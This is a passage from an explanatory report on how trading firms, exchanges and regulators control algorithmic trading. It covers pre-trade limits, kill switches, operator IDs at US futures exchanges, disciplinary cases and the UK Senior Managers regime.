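The result depends heavily on the settings. RTS 6 does not define what counts as applying a strategy once. If the firm counted each parent order as one application, a fault that kept sending child orders from a single parent order would never trigger the throttle. If the firm's only capital threshold were $500 million for the whole firm, the program could then buy for nearly 17 minutes before that threshold stopped it.

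### What limits miss

Limits are poor at catching losses that build up through normal-looking trades. A market-making program that usually trades 50,000 times a day needs a throttle set higher than that. If a fault makes it repeatedly buy 200 shares and sell them for two cents less per share, it loses only $4 each time but $100,000 over 25,000 round trips. Its position never exceeds about $10,000, and every order has a sensible price and size. A trader watching the program's profits would notice the problem long before the program hit any of these limits.

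A cap on order size would also have done little in the 2010 flash crash, because the program behind the large futures sale probably sent ordinary-sized child orders. A price collar might have slowed the sale as prices fell.

A firm can also build up too large a position through several strategies. Suppose five strategies each have a threshold of $10 million and each buys $8 million of the same bank's shares. The firm owns $40 million of the shares, but no strategy has exceeded its threshold. A firm-wide limit on that share would catch this, but both the US rule and RTS 6 require such finer limits only where appropriate. Even that limit would not help if one strategy bought the shares, another bought options on them and a third bought a fund that holds them.

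The market access rule also leaves out futures, because it covers only securities. SEC staff advise brokers to consider a customer's trading in all markets when choosing a threshold, but brokers only have to count securities orders sent to exchanges and alternative trading systems against it. A customer could therefore stay within the threshold while building the same exposure in futures. FINRA recommends compliance tools that can detect problems caused by several algorithms together, such as a firm unintentionally trading with itself. RTS 6 goes further by requiring firms to monitor across markets and products in real time.

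### Do limits make watching secondary?

The case for relying mainly on limits is that people are too slow. The SEC noted in 2010 that a program could send more than 1,000 orders a second. If it malfunctioned and sent orders that averaged 300 shares at $20, a two-minute delay in noticing would let through 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Even if staff reacted in ten seconds, the firm would have sent $60 million worth of orders, and it would have sent $30 million worth by the time an alert arrived at the five-second limit in RTS 6. On this view, people mostly deal with what is left after the limits have contained the damage, so a firm should spend on better limits before hiring more people to watch screens.

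This argument is right for fast faults, but people set the limits, and a poorly chosen limit gives little protection. SEC staff call the choice of a threshold a matter of reasonable business judgment, but they expect the firm to be able to show why it chose the figure, how the figure meaningfully limits exposure and how the firm checks that it is still appropriate. Firms have a commercial reason to prefer loose limits, because tight ones block good trades and annoy clients every week, while loose ones cause no trouble until something goes wrong. Limits will therefore tend to rise unless someone outside the trading desk reviews them. FINRA suggests that firms document their settings and review them periodically.

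People can also override the limits. After a credit or capital threshold has blocked orders, SEC staff allow the broker to raise the threshold where appropriate, if the broker follows its supervisory procedures and documents its reasons. FINRA recommends restricting traders' ability to get around the controls. Firms distinguish between a hard block, which the trader can't override, and a soft block, which only warns. A soft block works only if the trader reads the warning and takes it seriously. In 2022, a Citigroup trader overrode such warnings.

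RTS 6 sets stricter conditions for sending an order that the controls have blocked. The firm may override a block only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the override, and a designated individual must authorise it. A soft block that the trader can dismiss alone does not seem to meet those conditions. To use this procedure during a fast market, a firm needs people on duty who understand the order and the reason for the limit.

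## Kill switches and orderly shutdown

Kill functionality, usually called a "kill switch", is a firm's ability to cancel its unexecuted orders in an emergency. Article 12 of the European Commission's RTS 6 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all of the venues they use, including orders from individual traders, desks and clients. The article covers only the orders and doesn't mention the program that sent them.

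### One decision, any set of orders

According to ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), a published answer to a question about the rule, a firm with several trading systems may combine switches with procedures and does not need a single button that cancels everything in every asset class. But a single decision must lead to the immediate withdrawal of all the firm's orders or any subset of them. That is hard to achieve by telephone. If four systems have separate switches and a manager needs 30 seconds to reach each operator in turn, some orders will stay in the market for two minutes after the decision.

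To cancel only some of its open orders, a firm needs the labels that Article 12 requires, which tie each order to an algorithm and to a trader, desk or client. Suppose a firm has 8,000 open orders from 60 algorithms, and one faulty algorithm sent 150 of them. Accurate labels let staff cancel those 150 and then switch off the algorithm that sent them. Without labels, staff must either cancel all 8,000, including valid client orders, or leave the faulty ones in place while they investigate.

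Some firms buy this function from a vendor. CQG's *Emergency Controls* describes a screen that the software company built in response to MiFID II. Users can cancel orders by trader, customer, account, contract or algorithm, and they must first confirm the request. This adds a short delay but could prevent them from cancelling the wrong customer's orders.

### What the switch leaves behind

Cancelling orders does not undo trades, including any that happen while the cancellation is on its way to the venue.

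The program may also keep sending orders after its unexecuted ones are cancelled. In the earlier example of a faulty program buying a $50 stock, every order traded as soon as it reached the market, so there would have been no unexecuted orders to cancel, and the program would have kept buying $500,000 worth of shares a second. A market-making program may have quotes to cancel, but it may post them again when it detects that they are gone.

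An effective stop therefore has to block new orders as well, and UK regulators describe the kill switch in these broader terms. In a supervisory statement for banks and other firms it regulates, the PRA (2018) expects manual and automated controls that stop trading or shut users out, and that require a person to restart trading. The firm must also set out what happens to orders already placed. The statement also covers products outside RTS 6, such as spot foreign exchange. The FCA's *Algorithmic Trading Compliance in Wholesale Markets* (2018) likewise describes kill functionality as a means to disable trading. A London bank whose kill switch only cancels orders might comply with the wording of Article 12, but it would not meet the PRA's expectations.

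### Shutting down without disorder

Article 14 of RTS 6 requires a firm's business continuity plans to include arrangements for shutting down an algorithm or a whole trading system, a policy on when to use the kill functionality, and another way to manage outstanding orders and positions. The firm must be able to shut either down without creating disorderly trading conditions.

Shutting down a hedged strategy in an orderly way is harder than cancelling its orders. Suppose a program buys a basket of French shares and sells index futures against it, so that a general fall in the market costs the firm little. The program is meant to build up €20 million on each side, or leg, of the trade. It has bought €12 million of shares and sold €4 million of futures when a risk manager cancels all its orders and switches it off, leaving €8 million of shares unhedged.

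The firm now holds €8 million of unhedged shares because the cancelled orders included the futures sales that would have hedged them. If the market falls by 2% before anyone acts, the firm loses €160,000 on them.

A more orderly shutdown would block further share purchases, let the program sell another €8 million of futures, and then switch it off. This works if the fault is in the share-buying half. If the fault is in the hedging half, a trader has to sell the futures by hand, using a connection to the futures exchange that doesn't depend on the broken program.

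An abrupt stop can hurt other traders too. If a large market maker withdraws its prices for 2,000 options at once, anyone who needs to trade them may find few other offers. ESMA suggests gradual procedures to limit that risk.

Article 12 requires the ability to cancel orders immediately, which is in some tension with Article 14's requirement of an orderly shutdown. The right choice depends on the fault. When a program is flooding the market with wrong orders, every second adds to the damage, so immediate cancellation is probably less harmful even if it leaves an unhedged position. When a program is only losing money slowly or behaving oddly, staff usually have time to close its positions first. A firm should settle this in its usage policy, because it is hard to decide well during an incident. In 2012, Knight Capital had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

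### Who may press it

RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have access to the kill switch or contact "at all times" with someone who does, but it does not specify which employees should control the switch. If compliance staff have no access and the only two people who do are unreachable on a flight, the firm is in breach even if nothing goes wrong.

Risk and compliance staff may be able to reach the person who controls the kill switch without having the authority to order a stop. RTS 6 gives them the authority to challenge traders, but a trader could carry on despite the challenge. The PRA goes further and expects risk managers and other control staff to have the authority to restrict algorithmic trading. It also expects the kill switch to have a named owner and a written procedure that sets out what to consider when stopping and restarting trading.

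The procedure must identify who may restart trading, because a hasty restart can do as much damage as a late stop. This happened with the faulty program in the earlier example.

ESMA's 2026 briefing says that a firm using an outside provider's algorithm should have a contract that lets it suspend or end the trading without the provider's consent. Similarly, Article 21 requires a broker that offers direct electronic access to be able to stop a client's order flow, which goes further than Article 12's requirement that a firm be able to cancel its own orders.

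### Switches outside the firm

A firm's own kill switch may fail along with the system it is supposed to stop. A week after Knight's losses, *Taming Runaway Algos in the Wake of Knight* (Flanagan, 2012) quoted Michael Chin, the head of a risk software company, arguing that monitoring should therefore sit outside the trading system. The argument is sound, although Chin had an interest in making it because his company sold a device that cut the network connection.

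Cutting the connection may leave orders in the market. CME Group, which runs the large Chicago futures exchanges, can disconnect a disruptive trading session. According to CME Group's *About the Global Command Center (GCC)*, the session's orders stay active unless the trader has enabled "cancel on disconnect".

The European Commission's RTS 7 requires venues to have their own kill functionality. A venue must be able to cancel a member's orders when the member asks because a technical problem prevents it from deleting them itself, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the venue or regulator has suspended the member. A clearing member, which guarantees its clients' trades, can also ask for a suspension.

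US exchanges adopted kill switches under pressure. Markets Media's *Exchanges bank on kill switches to prevent future trading knightmares* reported that exchanges acted first after Knight's losses, possibly to head off stricter legislation. Later, after a three-hour breakdown at Nasdaq, exchange heads met with the SEC and agreed to introduce kill switches, according to Finextra's *US exchanges to deploy 'kill switches' in the wake of Nasdaq fall-over*.

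The tools differ a good deal. The table draws on a 2020 guide to Nasdaq's share markets, CME Group's *Kill Switch* and *Enforcing Kill Switch*, and Cboe's *Kill Switch Control*, which covers its futures exchange.

| | CME | Nasdaq shares | Cboe futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What triggers it** | The clearing firm, the executing firm or CME staff | The value of the firm's trading passes a limit the firm has set | The member or its clearing firm |
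| **New orders** | Blocked in under a second | Blocked | Rejected |
| **Open orders** | Cancelled, though this can take longer | Cancelled, with some exceptions | Cancelled only if the user chooses |
| **How trading resumes** | An administrator with the right permission lifts the block | The firm telephones the trade desk | The trade desk resets it, or the system restarts for the next trading segment |

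The kill switches at CME, Nasdaq and Cboe all stop new orders, which Article 12 does not expressly require, but each has gaps. CME's switch does not cancel mass quotes, the messages market makers use to post many prices at once. CME Group's *Message Impact* explains that a market maker can still withdraw these quotes itself, because CME lets through a message that cancels all of a firm's quotes. Nasdaq's switch does not cancel orders that Nasdaq has passed on to other exchanges. At Cboe, a block imposed late in one trading segment could lapse before anyone has repaired the trading program.

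Under CME's permissions, an executing firm can also see but not remove a block set by the clearing firm that guarantees its trades. But administrators at the same executing firm can undo each other's blocks, so two who disagree could switch trading off and on again.

An exchange's kill switch works only on orders in its own markets. Nasdaq counts trading separately on each of its three share markets, so a firm with a limit of $100 million on each could trade nearly $300 million without triggering a switch. If a firm's own switch fails while its program is malfunctioning on ten venues, it may need the switches of all ten.

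### Human and automatic triggers

The PRA expects both manual and automated switches. The main advantage of automated ones is speed. Suppose an alert takes 5 seconds to appear, a trader spends 30 seconds checking it and 40 seconds reaching the head of the desk, and the two need another 15 seconds to agree and press the switch. In those 90 seconds, the faulty program in the earlier example would buy $45 million of shares. An automatic trigger set at $10 million would stop it after 20 seconds.

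Firms can shorten the delay by letting the trader act alone, but the trader may hesitate because a false stop costs money and he or she will have to explain it. Even when the stop was right, nobody can measure exactly how much it saved. Stopping a profitable desk is harder still, even though a faulty program can show a profit for a while if it happens to be buying in a rising market.

How readily staff should stop a program depends on the costs of a false stop and a delay. Let *p* be the probability that the program is faulty, *L* the extra loss from letting a faulty program run while staff investigate, and *C* the cost of stopping a healthy one. Stopping is the better choice when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is equivalent to *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*). If a false stop costs $100,000 and a delay in stopping a faulty program costs $900,000, staff should stop the program whenever they think the chance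 of a fault is above 10%. Someone who stops programs at just over 10% will be wrong almost nine times out of ten, so a manager who criticises every false stop will teach staff to wait much too long.

Someone has to choose the threshold for an automatic kill switch, and fear that a false stop will hurt their career can lead them to set it higher. Suppose a firm normally trades $400 million of shares a day on Nasdaq and sets its limit at $1 billion to leave room for busy days. If the faulty program starts when the firm has already traded $400 million, the switch will take another 20 minutes to fire. Nasdaq emails the firm at 50%, 75%, 85%, 90% and 95% of the limit, so someone reading those emails might well act before the switch does.

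Automatic stops can also make a bad market worse if many firms use similar triggers. SEC and CFTC staff reported that during the 2010 flash crash, many firms' systems paused automatically when prices fell sharply, and some firms then withdrew from the market. Each pause may have been prudent for the firm, but together the pauses left fewer buyers.

It seems best for software to block new orders when the signs are clear, such as a burst of duplicates or a breached position limit, and for people to decide how to close the positions and when to restart. But even a clear sign can mislead. Cancel on disconnect, which CME Group's *Risk Management Services* lists among its order controls, cancels orders when a connection drops unexpectedly. For the hedged strategy above, a brief network fault could cancel the futures orders and leave the share orders active on another exchange.

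### How often firms use and test the switches

There is very little public evidence on how often firms use or test their kill switches. The FCA's 2018 report praises firms that list the kill functionality for each strategy in their inventory of algorithms, but its chapter on risk controls doesn't say how often anyone had used it. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), which covered ten principal trading firms, gives no figures for use or testing either. It found that some inventories didn't name the people approved to operate an algorithm. In an emergency, staff at those firms could lose time finding out whom to call.

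Firms must review and test their continuity arrangements every year, including the shutdown plans, and their annual stress tests must cover the kill functionality. The PRA also expects firms to check how quickly the kill switch works. Venues must require their members to test how their systems handle cancel on disconnect before deploying or substantially updating those systems.

RTS 6 requires firms to run their annual stress tests without affecting live trading. A firm can therefore pass by cancelling simulated orders on a copy of its system, but it learns much less than it would from a live test about whether the kill switch would work on the real system in a busy market.

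## Named human operators at futures exchanges

US futures exchanges require each order to carry a code for the person or team responsible for it. On CME Group's four exchanges, this code is the operator ID, also called Tag 50 after the message field that holds it. Rule 576 forbids entering an order under another person's ID.

### Whom the code identifies

A manual order carries the ID of the person who entered it. An order from an automated system carries the ID of whoever is responsible for monitoring the system when the order is sent, according to CME Group's *CME Globex Operator ID Requirements* (2020), the current notice on the rule. If one trader starts a program at 8:00 and a colleague takes over monitoring at 16:00, orders from then on must carry the colleague's ID. CME Group's *Operator ID (“Tag 50 ID”) Required on All CME Globex Orders* (2009) already required an ID unique to the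 person or same-shift team running the system.

Someone who runs a trading system alone uses an individual ID and must actively monitor the system at all times. People who run a system together at the same time can share a team ID. CME Group's *Registering Operator ID / Tag 50* explains that to register a team ID, a firm must list at least two members and give each a role. The roles are head trader, trader, trading monitor, risk monitor and technical manager. Every team needs a head trader, usually its most senior member or the one primarily responsible for its activity.

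The head trader must work the same shift as the team, because the ID must represent people who are working together. A manager who makes the decisions about a system that runs day and night therefore can't be the head trader for every shift. Risk managers who review the whole firm's exposure are not part of the team. If one of them intervenes in a system by hand, the order is sent under that person's own ID.

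Team members must also use their individual IDs for manual orders, even during a malfunction. In the earlier example of a half-hedged strategy, the trader who sells the missing futures by hand would have to use their own ID instead of the team's code. This rule is sensible because it lets the exchange distinguish the trader's corrections from the program's errors.

The exchange doesn't always know who a code identifies. Firms must register the IDs of members, their employees and traders who pay reduced fees, but many other traders don't have to be registered. For those, the exchange asks the clearing member, which must identify the person or team immediately. Some clients trade through an omnibus account, which pools the trades of several customers whose names the clearing member may not have. In that case, the clearing member must get the name from the client.

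### ICE and Cboe

ICE Futures U.S. uses Authorized Trader IDs. Under ICE's *Trader Identification requirements* (2026), people who run an automated system together may share an ID, for example when one person adjusts the pricing while others watch the positions. The document has no rule about shift changes, but it requires each connection to the exchange to have a responsible person with the authority to change or withdraw any order sent through it. CME's notice has no such requirement, so a head trader whom CME calls might need someone else's permission to act.

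ICE also allows several strategies to share one ID if the same person or team has primary responsibility for all of them and the strategies cannot trade against each other. Otherwise each strategy needs its own ID.

The Cboe Futures Exchange separates people from programs more strictly. The 2017 text of its Rule 303A bars the use of a person's ID for an automated system. The exchange rejects automated orders that lack their own ID, according to *CFE ATS Operator ID Reporting and Configuration* (2025), a guide by the software vendor Trading Technologies. The vendor adds that one ID may be enough for a team that monitors a single coordinated strategy across different shifts, but it tells firms to check their own case with the exchange. CME would require a new ID at each change of team.

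CME lets one person use the same ID for manual and automated orders, as long as a separate marker on each message shows which kind it is. ICE also requires a marker, but ICE Futures U.S. (2026) does not reject orders that lack it and relies instead on later review and discipline. A missing marker could therefore go unnoticed for months, whereas a rejected order would make the firm fix its settings the same day.

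### The duty to supervise a program

CME's Rule 432.W makes it an offence to fail to diligently supervise employees and agents. The current guidance is in *Issuance of CME Group Market Regulation Advisory Notice RA2403-5 Concerning Supervisory Responsibilities* (2024), filed by NYMEX, one of CME Group's four exchanges. Under this guidance, an automated trading system is an agent of the firm that operates it. A companion rule makes firms strictly liable for their agents, so a firm is responsible for what its program does even if the firm was careful. Failing to supervise the program diligently carries an additional penalty under Rule 432.W.

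A member firm's strict liability covers only its own systems. National Law Review reported CME staff's view that a firm is not strictly liable for a program its customer operates, because the customer has the duty to supervise it. This is more lenient than RTS 6 or the market access rule, which hold the broker responsible for the controls on its clients' orders. But brokers and other intermediaries must take reasonable measures once they are on notice that a customer may have broken a rule.

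Firms must monitor their systems while they are running and take immediate corrective action if something goes wrong. NYMEX lists failures that CME has punished, including leaving a system unattended, failing to stop a trader from overriding a safeguard that had disabled a system, and redeploying a system after a malfunction without finding the cause. A firm must also be able to reconstruct a system's decisions and actions, whatever technology it uses.

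CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2015) describes the best-known case, which involved Wolverine Trading. Over several hours on 21 March 2014, Wolverine's system sent the exchange more than 27,000 requests to resend earlier messages, because the firm had misnamed a log of message numbers. CME tried to contact the firm, but the requests continued until CME closed all the firm's ports, the connections through which it traded. The disciplinary panel found that Wolverine's monitoring and internal notification were not good enough to recognise or stop the problem, and fined the firm $125,000. Wolverine neither admitted nor denied the violation.

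An operator ID would have added nothing here, because CME knew which firm to contact and, under the current notice, resend requests are administrative messages that need no ID. The firm lacked a process for making someone responsible for dealing with unusual message traffic. The 27,000 requests arrived over three hours, an average of two or three a second, which was slow enough for a person to notice and stop them.

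A separate CME Group *Notice of Disciplinary Action* reports that another firm, 303 Proprietary Trading, sent about as many resend messages in less than two seconds in May 2013. No one could have reacted in time, so only an automatic limit would have helped. CME quoted Rule 432.W in both cases, which suggests that diligent supervision includes designing controls as well as monitoring.

The trading firm Port 22 took eight months to fix a faulty system after CME first told it about the problem, and its monitoring missed every incident, according to CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2015). The firm had spotted the potential problem in testing but deployed the system anyway. It paid $55,000.

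The duty also applies to individuals. In February 2024, CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2024) announced a $20,000 fine and a suspension for a trader who had set an automated system to place orders later. The panel found that the trader neither considered market conditions before letting the system send the orders nor monitored how they traded, and that several markets moved sharply as a result. The panel cited the rules on disruptive trading and supervision but not Rule 576, so the case did not depend on a wrong ID.

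In February 2026, CME Group fined Hertshten Group $95,000, partly for failing to supervise its agents, after an episode that led the exchange to adjust prices in interest-rate futures (CME Group, 2026).

### What a wrong ID costs

Fines for registration errors alone are too small to be much of a deterrent to large banks. Citigroup paid $1,000 for failing to keep its registrations accurate in the first quarter of 2024, according to CME Group's *Notice of Summary Action* (2024). UBS paid $10,000 across the four exchanges for a similar failure in the previous quarter, and some of its IDs were not unique, according to CME Group's *Notice of Summary Action* (2024).

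Penalties rise when the use of a wrong ID is combined with other misconduct. Wing Fung Futures, whose employees entered orders under clients' IDs, paid $100,000 in July 2024. CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2024) shows that the firm had also run an automated system that took the opposite side of positions held by clients who regularly lost money. Its leaders either did not know the exchange's rules or did not understand them. FX News Group's *CME Group fines, suspends trader for alleged rule violations* reported that in May 2025 an independent trader accepted a $25,000 fine and a suspension for moving money between two accounts through trades that appeared prearranged, some of them entered under someone else's ID. Both cases were settled without an admission.

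The latest case involved two hedge fund traders, one of whom had placed orders under the other's ID. Hedgeweek's *CME fines edge fund traders over disruptive trading* reported fines of $55,000 and $45,000 and an order to give up about $247,000 in profits. The trader who had used the other's ID was also suspended for one month, ending in September 2026.

These cases show why an exchange wants accurate codes, although none was decided on whether someone was watching an automated system. In an earlier case, CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2022) reported that Tanius Technology had let several employees trade under one ID and had given the exchange inconsistent information about who used which ID. During the same period, one of its traders entered orders with the intent to cancel them. Investigators who suspect that kind of trading need to know whose intent to examine, which is harder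 to establish when traders share an ID.

These few notices can't show how common wrong IDs are, because Cornerstone Research's *Trends in CME Disciplinary Notices* counted 846 CME actions between 2018 and 2024.

### The federal rule that never came

When the CFTC began writing federal duties for algorithmic traders, its rules dated from the era of trading pits and were designed for people making decisions at human speed. By 2014, automated systems were on at least one side of almost 80% of trading volume in some asset classes. Many of the principal trading firms using these systems were not registered with the CFTC.

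In December 2015 the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* proposed a single set of rules for automated trading in US derivatives. It would have required pre-trade limits and set standards for how firms develop, test and monitor their systems, according to WatersTechnology's *CFTC Publishes New Wide-Ranging Automated Trading Rule For Futures*. Firms would also have had to report on their controls to the exchanges each year, and some would have had to register with the CFTC for the first time. The proposal excluded orders that a person entered manually and no program altered, according to Delta Strategy Group (2016).

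The industry objected to the cost of the proposal. Commenters called its three levels of limits (at the trading firm, its broker and the exchange) redundant. Some estimated that thousands of traders would have to register, and others argued that the annual reports would do little to reduce risk.

The most heated dispute was over a proposed requirement that firms keep their source code in a repository and let the CFTC inspect it under its general recordkeeping rules. A trading firm's code is often its most valuable secret, and a leak could destroy a strategy. But a regulator investigating a malfunction can hardly establish its cause without seeing the code.

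The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), a revised proposal, was less strict than the original on most points. It cut the levels of control from three to two, let trading firms delegate their limits to a broker, and replaced the annual reports with a certification. A new volume threshold would have confined the main duties to about 120 firms. But the revision extended the pre-trade limits to all electronic orders.

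Bloomberg Law's *Automated Trading Firm Fined for Computer Problems* (2016) reported that CME fined Aardvark Trading $205,000 after the firm's badly configured and poorly tested system distorted prices and volumes in interest-rate futures. Supporters of federal rules could cite the malfunction, though opponents could answer that the exchange had punished it without any new rule.

In 2020 the CFTC withdrew the proposal and adopted three principles for exchanges. Exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading, put all electronic orders through their own pre-trade controls, and promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. The principles do not require a source code repository or set a federal standard for how a trading firm monitors its systems.

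Relying on principles lets exchanges, which know their own markets, update a notice in weeks, whereas the CFTC spent five years on a rule it never adopted. But an exchange earns fees from the firms it disciplines, and each exchange can settle for a different standard. Exchanges already differ over shift changes, though this inconsistency has been a modest problem so far. The CFTC's withdrawal of the rule probably changed little about monitoring at CME, where Rule 432.W already required it. But the exchange is the first to discipline a firm that neglects its monitoring, and the exchange's penalties are often small.

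### Europe's codes name the algorithm

In the EU, MiFID II's companion rules on order records and transaction reports use one code for the investment decision within the firm and another for the execution. Each code identifies either a person or an algorithm. If both took part in an execution, the firm reports whichever was primarily responsible, using criteria it set in advance. An algorithm's code must stay the same over time, and the firm can't reuse it for another algorithm.

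Suppose a firm has one trader and 40 programs, and one of the programs goes wrong. The EU record identifies the program, but the regulator has to ask the firm who was running it, while the CME record identifies the trader, and CME has to ask which program sent the orders. An order that carried both codes would identify both the trader and the program. Under RTS 6, firms are expected to be able to match each program to the person running it, but UK supervisors have found algorithm inventories that leave out the approved operators.

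### A name does not show that anyone was watching

An exchange can use the operator ID on an order to identify whom to call and, if necessary, discipline. The ID doesn't show that the person was watching the screen, because software fills it in. ICE explains that the trading system can attach the ID automatically at login and that the trader may never see it. If the trader goes to lunch and leaves the program running, its orders still carry the trader's ID.

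Suppose a firm runs 240 strategies around the clock with 12 people in three shifts of four. It sends every order under one team ID, and the registered head trader works days. At 3:00 a.m., a strategy starts flooding the market with orders. The exchange looks up the ID, finds all 12 names, and calls the head trader, who is asleep.

This arrangement breaks CME's rules. The firm needs a team ID for each of the three shifts, with a head trader who works that shift, so the exchange would then reach someone at work. The Cboe guidance might permit a single ID, but only if the 240 strategies amounted to one coordinated strategy, which is hard to believe.

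CME Group sets no limit on how many systems a person or firm may run, "subject to their ability to effectively monitor" them. Its rule on teams requires more registrations when a firm divides the work clearly. If the four people on a shift take 60 strategies each, they are primarily responsible for different systems, so the firm may not group them under one ID. If all four are vaguely responsible for all 240, one ID is enough. The clearer division is probably safer, because nobody can assume that a colleague is watching.

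Naming operators may still improve their attention indirectly. A trader who knows that every order carries their code has a reason to refuse to monitor a 61st strategy. The incentive is weaker in a team, and weaker still if the firm pays the fine, as Wolverine did. UK law goes further by making some senior executives personally liable.

An exchange needs other evidence to learn whether anyone was watching. CME can require a person who runs a system over long hours to demonstrate "an effective means to monitor" it, but working screens and alerts show only that monitoring was possible. When CME assesses a firm's supervision, it also considers how long the misconduct lasted and whether the firm discovered it before the exchange did. Those are much better signs of attention, but they appear only after something has gone wrong. Although CME's notice on operator IDs doesn't require it, a firm could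 get similar evidence earlier by recording how long staff take to acknowledge each alert and by sending an occasional test alert at 3:00 a.m.

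## Personal accountability under the UK Senior Managers and Certification Regime

A futures exchange can use an operator ID to find the person running a trading program. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR), UK regulators can also identify and fine the executive responsible for the whole business. FCA rules forbid firms to pay fines imposed on their staff.

The regime grew out of the 2008 financial crisis. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The regime began with banks in 2016 and covered most regulated firms by 2021, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026).

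### The three tiers

Senior Managers form the top tier of the regime. A firm needs a regulator's approval before it appoints one, and each has a statement of responsibilities setting out what they are in charge of. No Senior Manager role exists specifically for algorithmic trading. At a large bank, the head of the markets business or the chief operations officer might be responsible for it.

The second tier consists of certified staff, who are not Senior Managers but could do significant harm to the firm or its customers. Every year, the firm itself must assess whether they are fit and proper for the job and issue a certificate (HM Treasury, *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime*, 2026). This tier includes people who approve trading algorithms or manage the monitoring of the algorithms' compliance with the rules.

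The third tier is a set of conduct rules for almost everyone at the firm except ancillary staff, such as receptionists. They require integrity, due skill and care, openness with regulators and proper standards of market conduct. A junior trader who silences an alert without reading it might break the rule on due care, even without holding a certificate. Senior Managers have extra rules, including one to delegate only to suitable people and oversee the delegated work.

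A firm's size affects which of its staff are Senior Managers and which are only certified. Under the FCA's Handbook, the chief risk officer of a "core" firm, the category for most ordinary firms, is only certified unless they are also an executive director. The head of the independent risk function that RTS 6 requires may therefore be only certified at a small trading firm, while the counterpart at a big bank is a Senior Manager.

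### Who counts as approving an algorithm

Chapter 27 of SYSC, the part of the Handbook on systems and controls, sets out the algorithmic trading certification function. The function covers anyone who approves the deployment of a trading algorithm, an amendment to one or a combination of several. It also covers anyone who decides whether an algorithm complies with the firm's obligations, including the rules of regulators and trading venues, and anyone with significant responsibility for managing the monitoring of that compliance. This work includes testing.

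The function would not cover a trader who monitors live orders under Article 16 of RTS 6 but has no management responsibility. Many such traders need a certificate anyway, for example because they trade the firm's money and could cause it significant harm.

Under the FCA's definition, a firm deploys an algorithm when the algorithm becomes capable of generating orders, even if it has not yet sent one, and again when the firm connects it to a venue where it has not traded before. The definition also covers algorithms bought from a vendor.

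Approvals often need several signatures. If a risk manager signs off an algorithm's limits and a technology manager signs off its code, both have approved it. If two people of different rank sign off the same aspect, only the more senior one counts as the approver, provided the firm's procedures require that person to review the junior's decision in detail. If the procedures do not require that review, both count.

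How this guidance applies depends on what the procedures require. If they require a detailed review, a manager who signs 30 updates a day without reading them is arguably the sole approver of all 30.

### What the PRA asks of boards and Senior Managers

In SS5/18, the supervisory statement that covers kill switches, the PRA expects a firm's board to keep an up-to-date understanding of the firm's algorithmic trading and its most important risk controls, and to identify the Senior Manager or managers responsible for algorithmic trading. Simmons & Simmons' *Risk alert* notes that this responsibility must appear in the manager's statement of responsibilities, and finds that SS5/18 places a clear emphasis on senior management.

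Like the kill switch, the inventories of algorithms and risk controls need owners. The firm must keep these inventories accurate and have a process for reviewing incidents. The PRA counts it as an incident whenever an algorithm or risk control does not operate as intended. A price collar that fails to block a test order is therefore an incident even though nobody lost money, and the Senior Manager can learn from it.

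The *Testing and deployment* chapter of the same PRA statement calls for testing by a competent team that did not help write the code. The team must document any material differences between the test and live environments. Before deployment, the firm must assess the trading system's latency.

Any variation of an algorithm counts as a new algorithm and needs its own tests and approval. A bank with 200 algorithms, each adapted for five regions, must therefore test and approve 1,000. This is expensive, but a regional version may face different price increments or trading hours, and tests of the original would not reveal faults in how it handles them. The PRA does not limit how many algorithms one Senior Manager may be responsible for.

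### The duty of responsibility

Parliament originally planned to presume Senior Managers responsible for breaches in their areas unless they could prove otherwise. It dropped that presumption before it took effect and put the burden of proof on the regulators.

To sanction a Senior Manager under this duty, the FCA or PRA must show that the firm broke a regulatory requirement and that the manager was responsible at the time for the activity in which the breach occurred. It must also show that the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it from continuing.

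Under its enforcement guidance, the FCA compares a Senior Manager's conduct with what a competent Senior Manager would have done at the time, in the same role and circumstances, without the benefit of hindsight. It considers how long the manager had been in the job, what they knew or should have known, whether they delegated to someone with enough skill and capacity, and how well they oversaw that person.

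Nobody can personally supervise a large trading business, so delegation is essential to the defence. But the manager must still follow up on any problem they delegate.

### A missed alert among 1,000 algorithms

Suppose a bank's head of electronic trading is the Senior Manager responsible for 1,000 algorithms. The algorithms generate 400 alerts a day, which eight people handle, so each person receives one about every ten minutes. The German version of an execution algorithm starts buying at bad prices. The alert appears within five seconds, but the trader on duty is busy with another alert and does not open it for 20 minutes, and the bank loses £6 million.

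The regulator would first have to show that the bank broke a rule, such as the duty to respond to problems in a timely manner. If it did, the argument about the Senior Manager would mostly be about the months before the loss, since nobody would expect the head of the business to have seen the alert.

A firm's reports might show that staff took more than five minutes to open 2% of alerts in March (eight a day) and 9% in June (36 a day). If the Senior Manager read the June report, hired two more people and froze new deployments until they started, that would be a good defence, even if the loss came a week before the new staff arrived. If the manager noted the report and did nothing, it would become some of the regulator's best evidence. A manager who had never asked for such a report would hardly be better off, because the FCA considers what the manager should have known.

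These records would matter most:

| Record | What it would need to show |
|---|---|
| Delegation and duty rota | Who ran the monitoring that afternoon, and why the Senior Manager thought that person capable |
| Inventory entry | The German version had its own owner, independent tests and approval |
| Monthly monitoring reports | Alerts per person, response times and how they were changing |
| Minutes and budgets | What the Senior Manager asked, and what the firm changed as a result |
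| Incident reviews | The firm fixed the causes of earlier missed alerts |
| Kill-switch tests | Staff could stop one algorithm quickly, and knew who had the authority to do it |

Grant Thornton's *Firms urged to act as FCA review reveals shortfalls in algo trading* similarly advises that management information should include more than logs of what the firm has deployed. The most persuasive record is probably of a decision that set the firm back, such as delaying a launch, since even a long policy signed by the manager shows only that the firm had a policy.

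If the algorithm had done the same damage in 20 seconds, faster responses would have saved the bank little. The questions would then be who set the algorithm's pre-trade limits and when the Senior Manager last had someone independent check them.

### Cases against individuals

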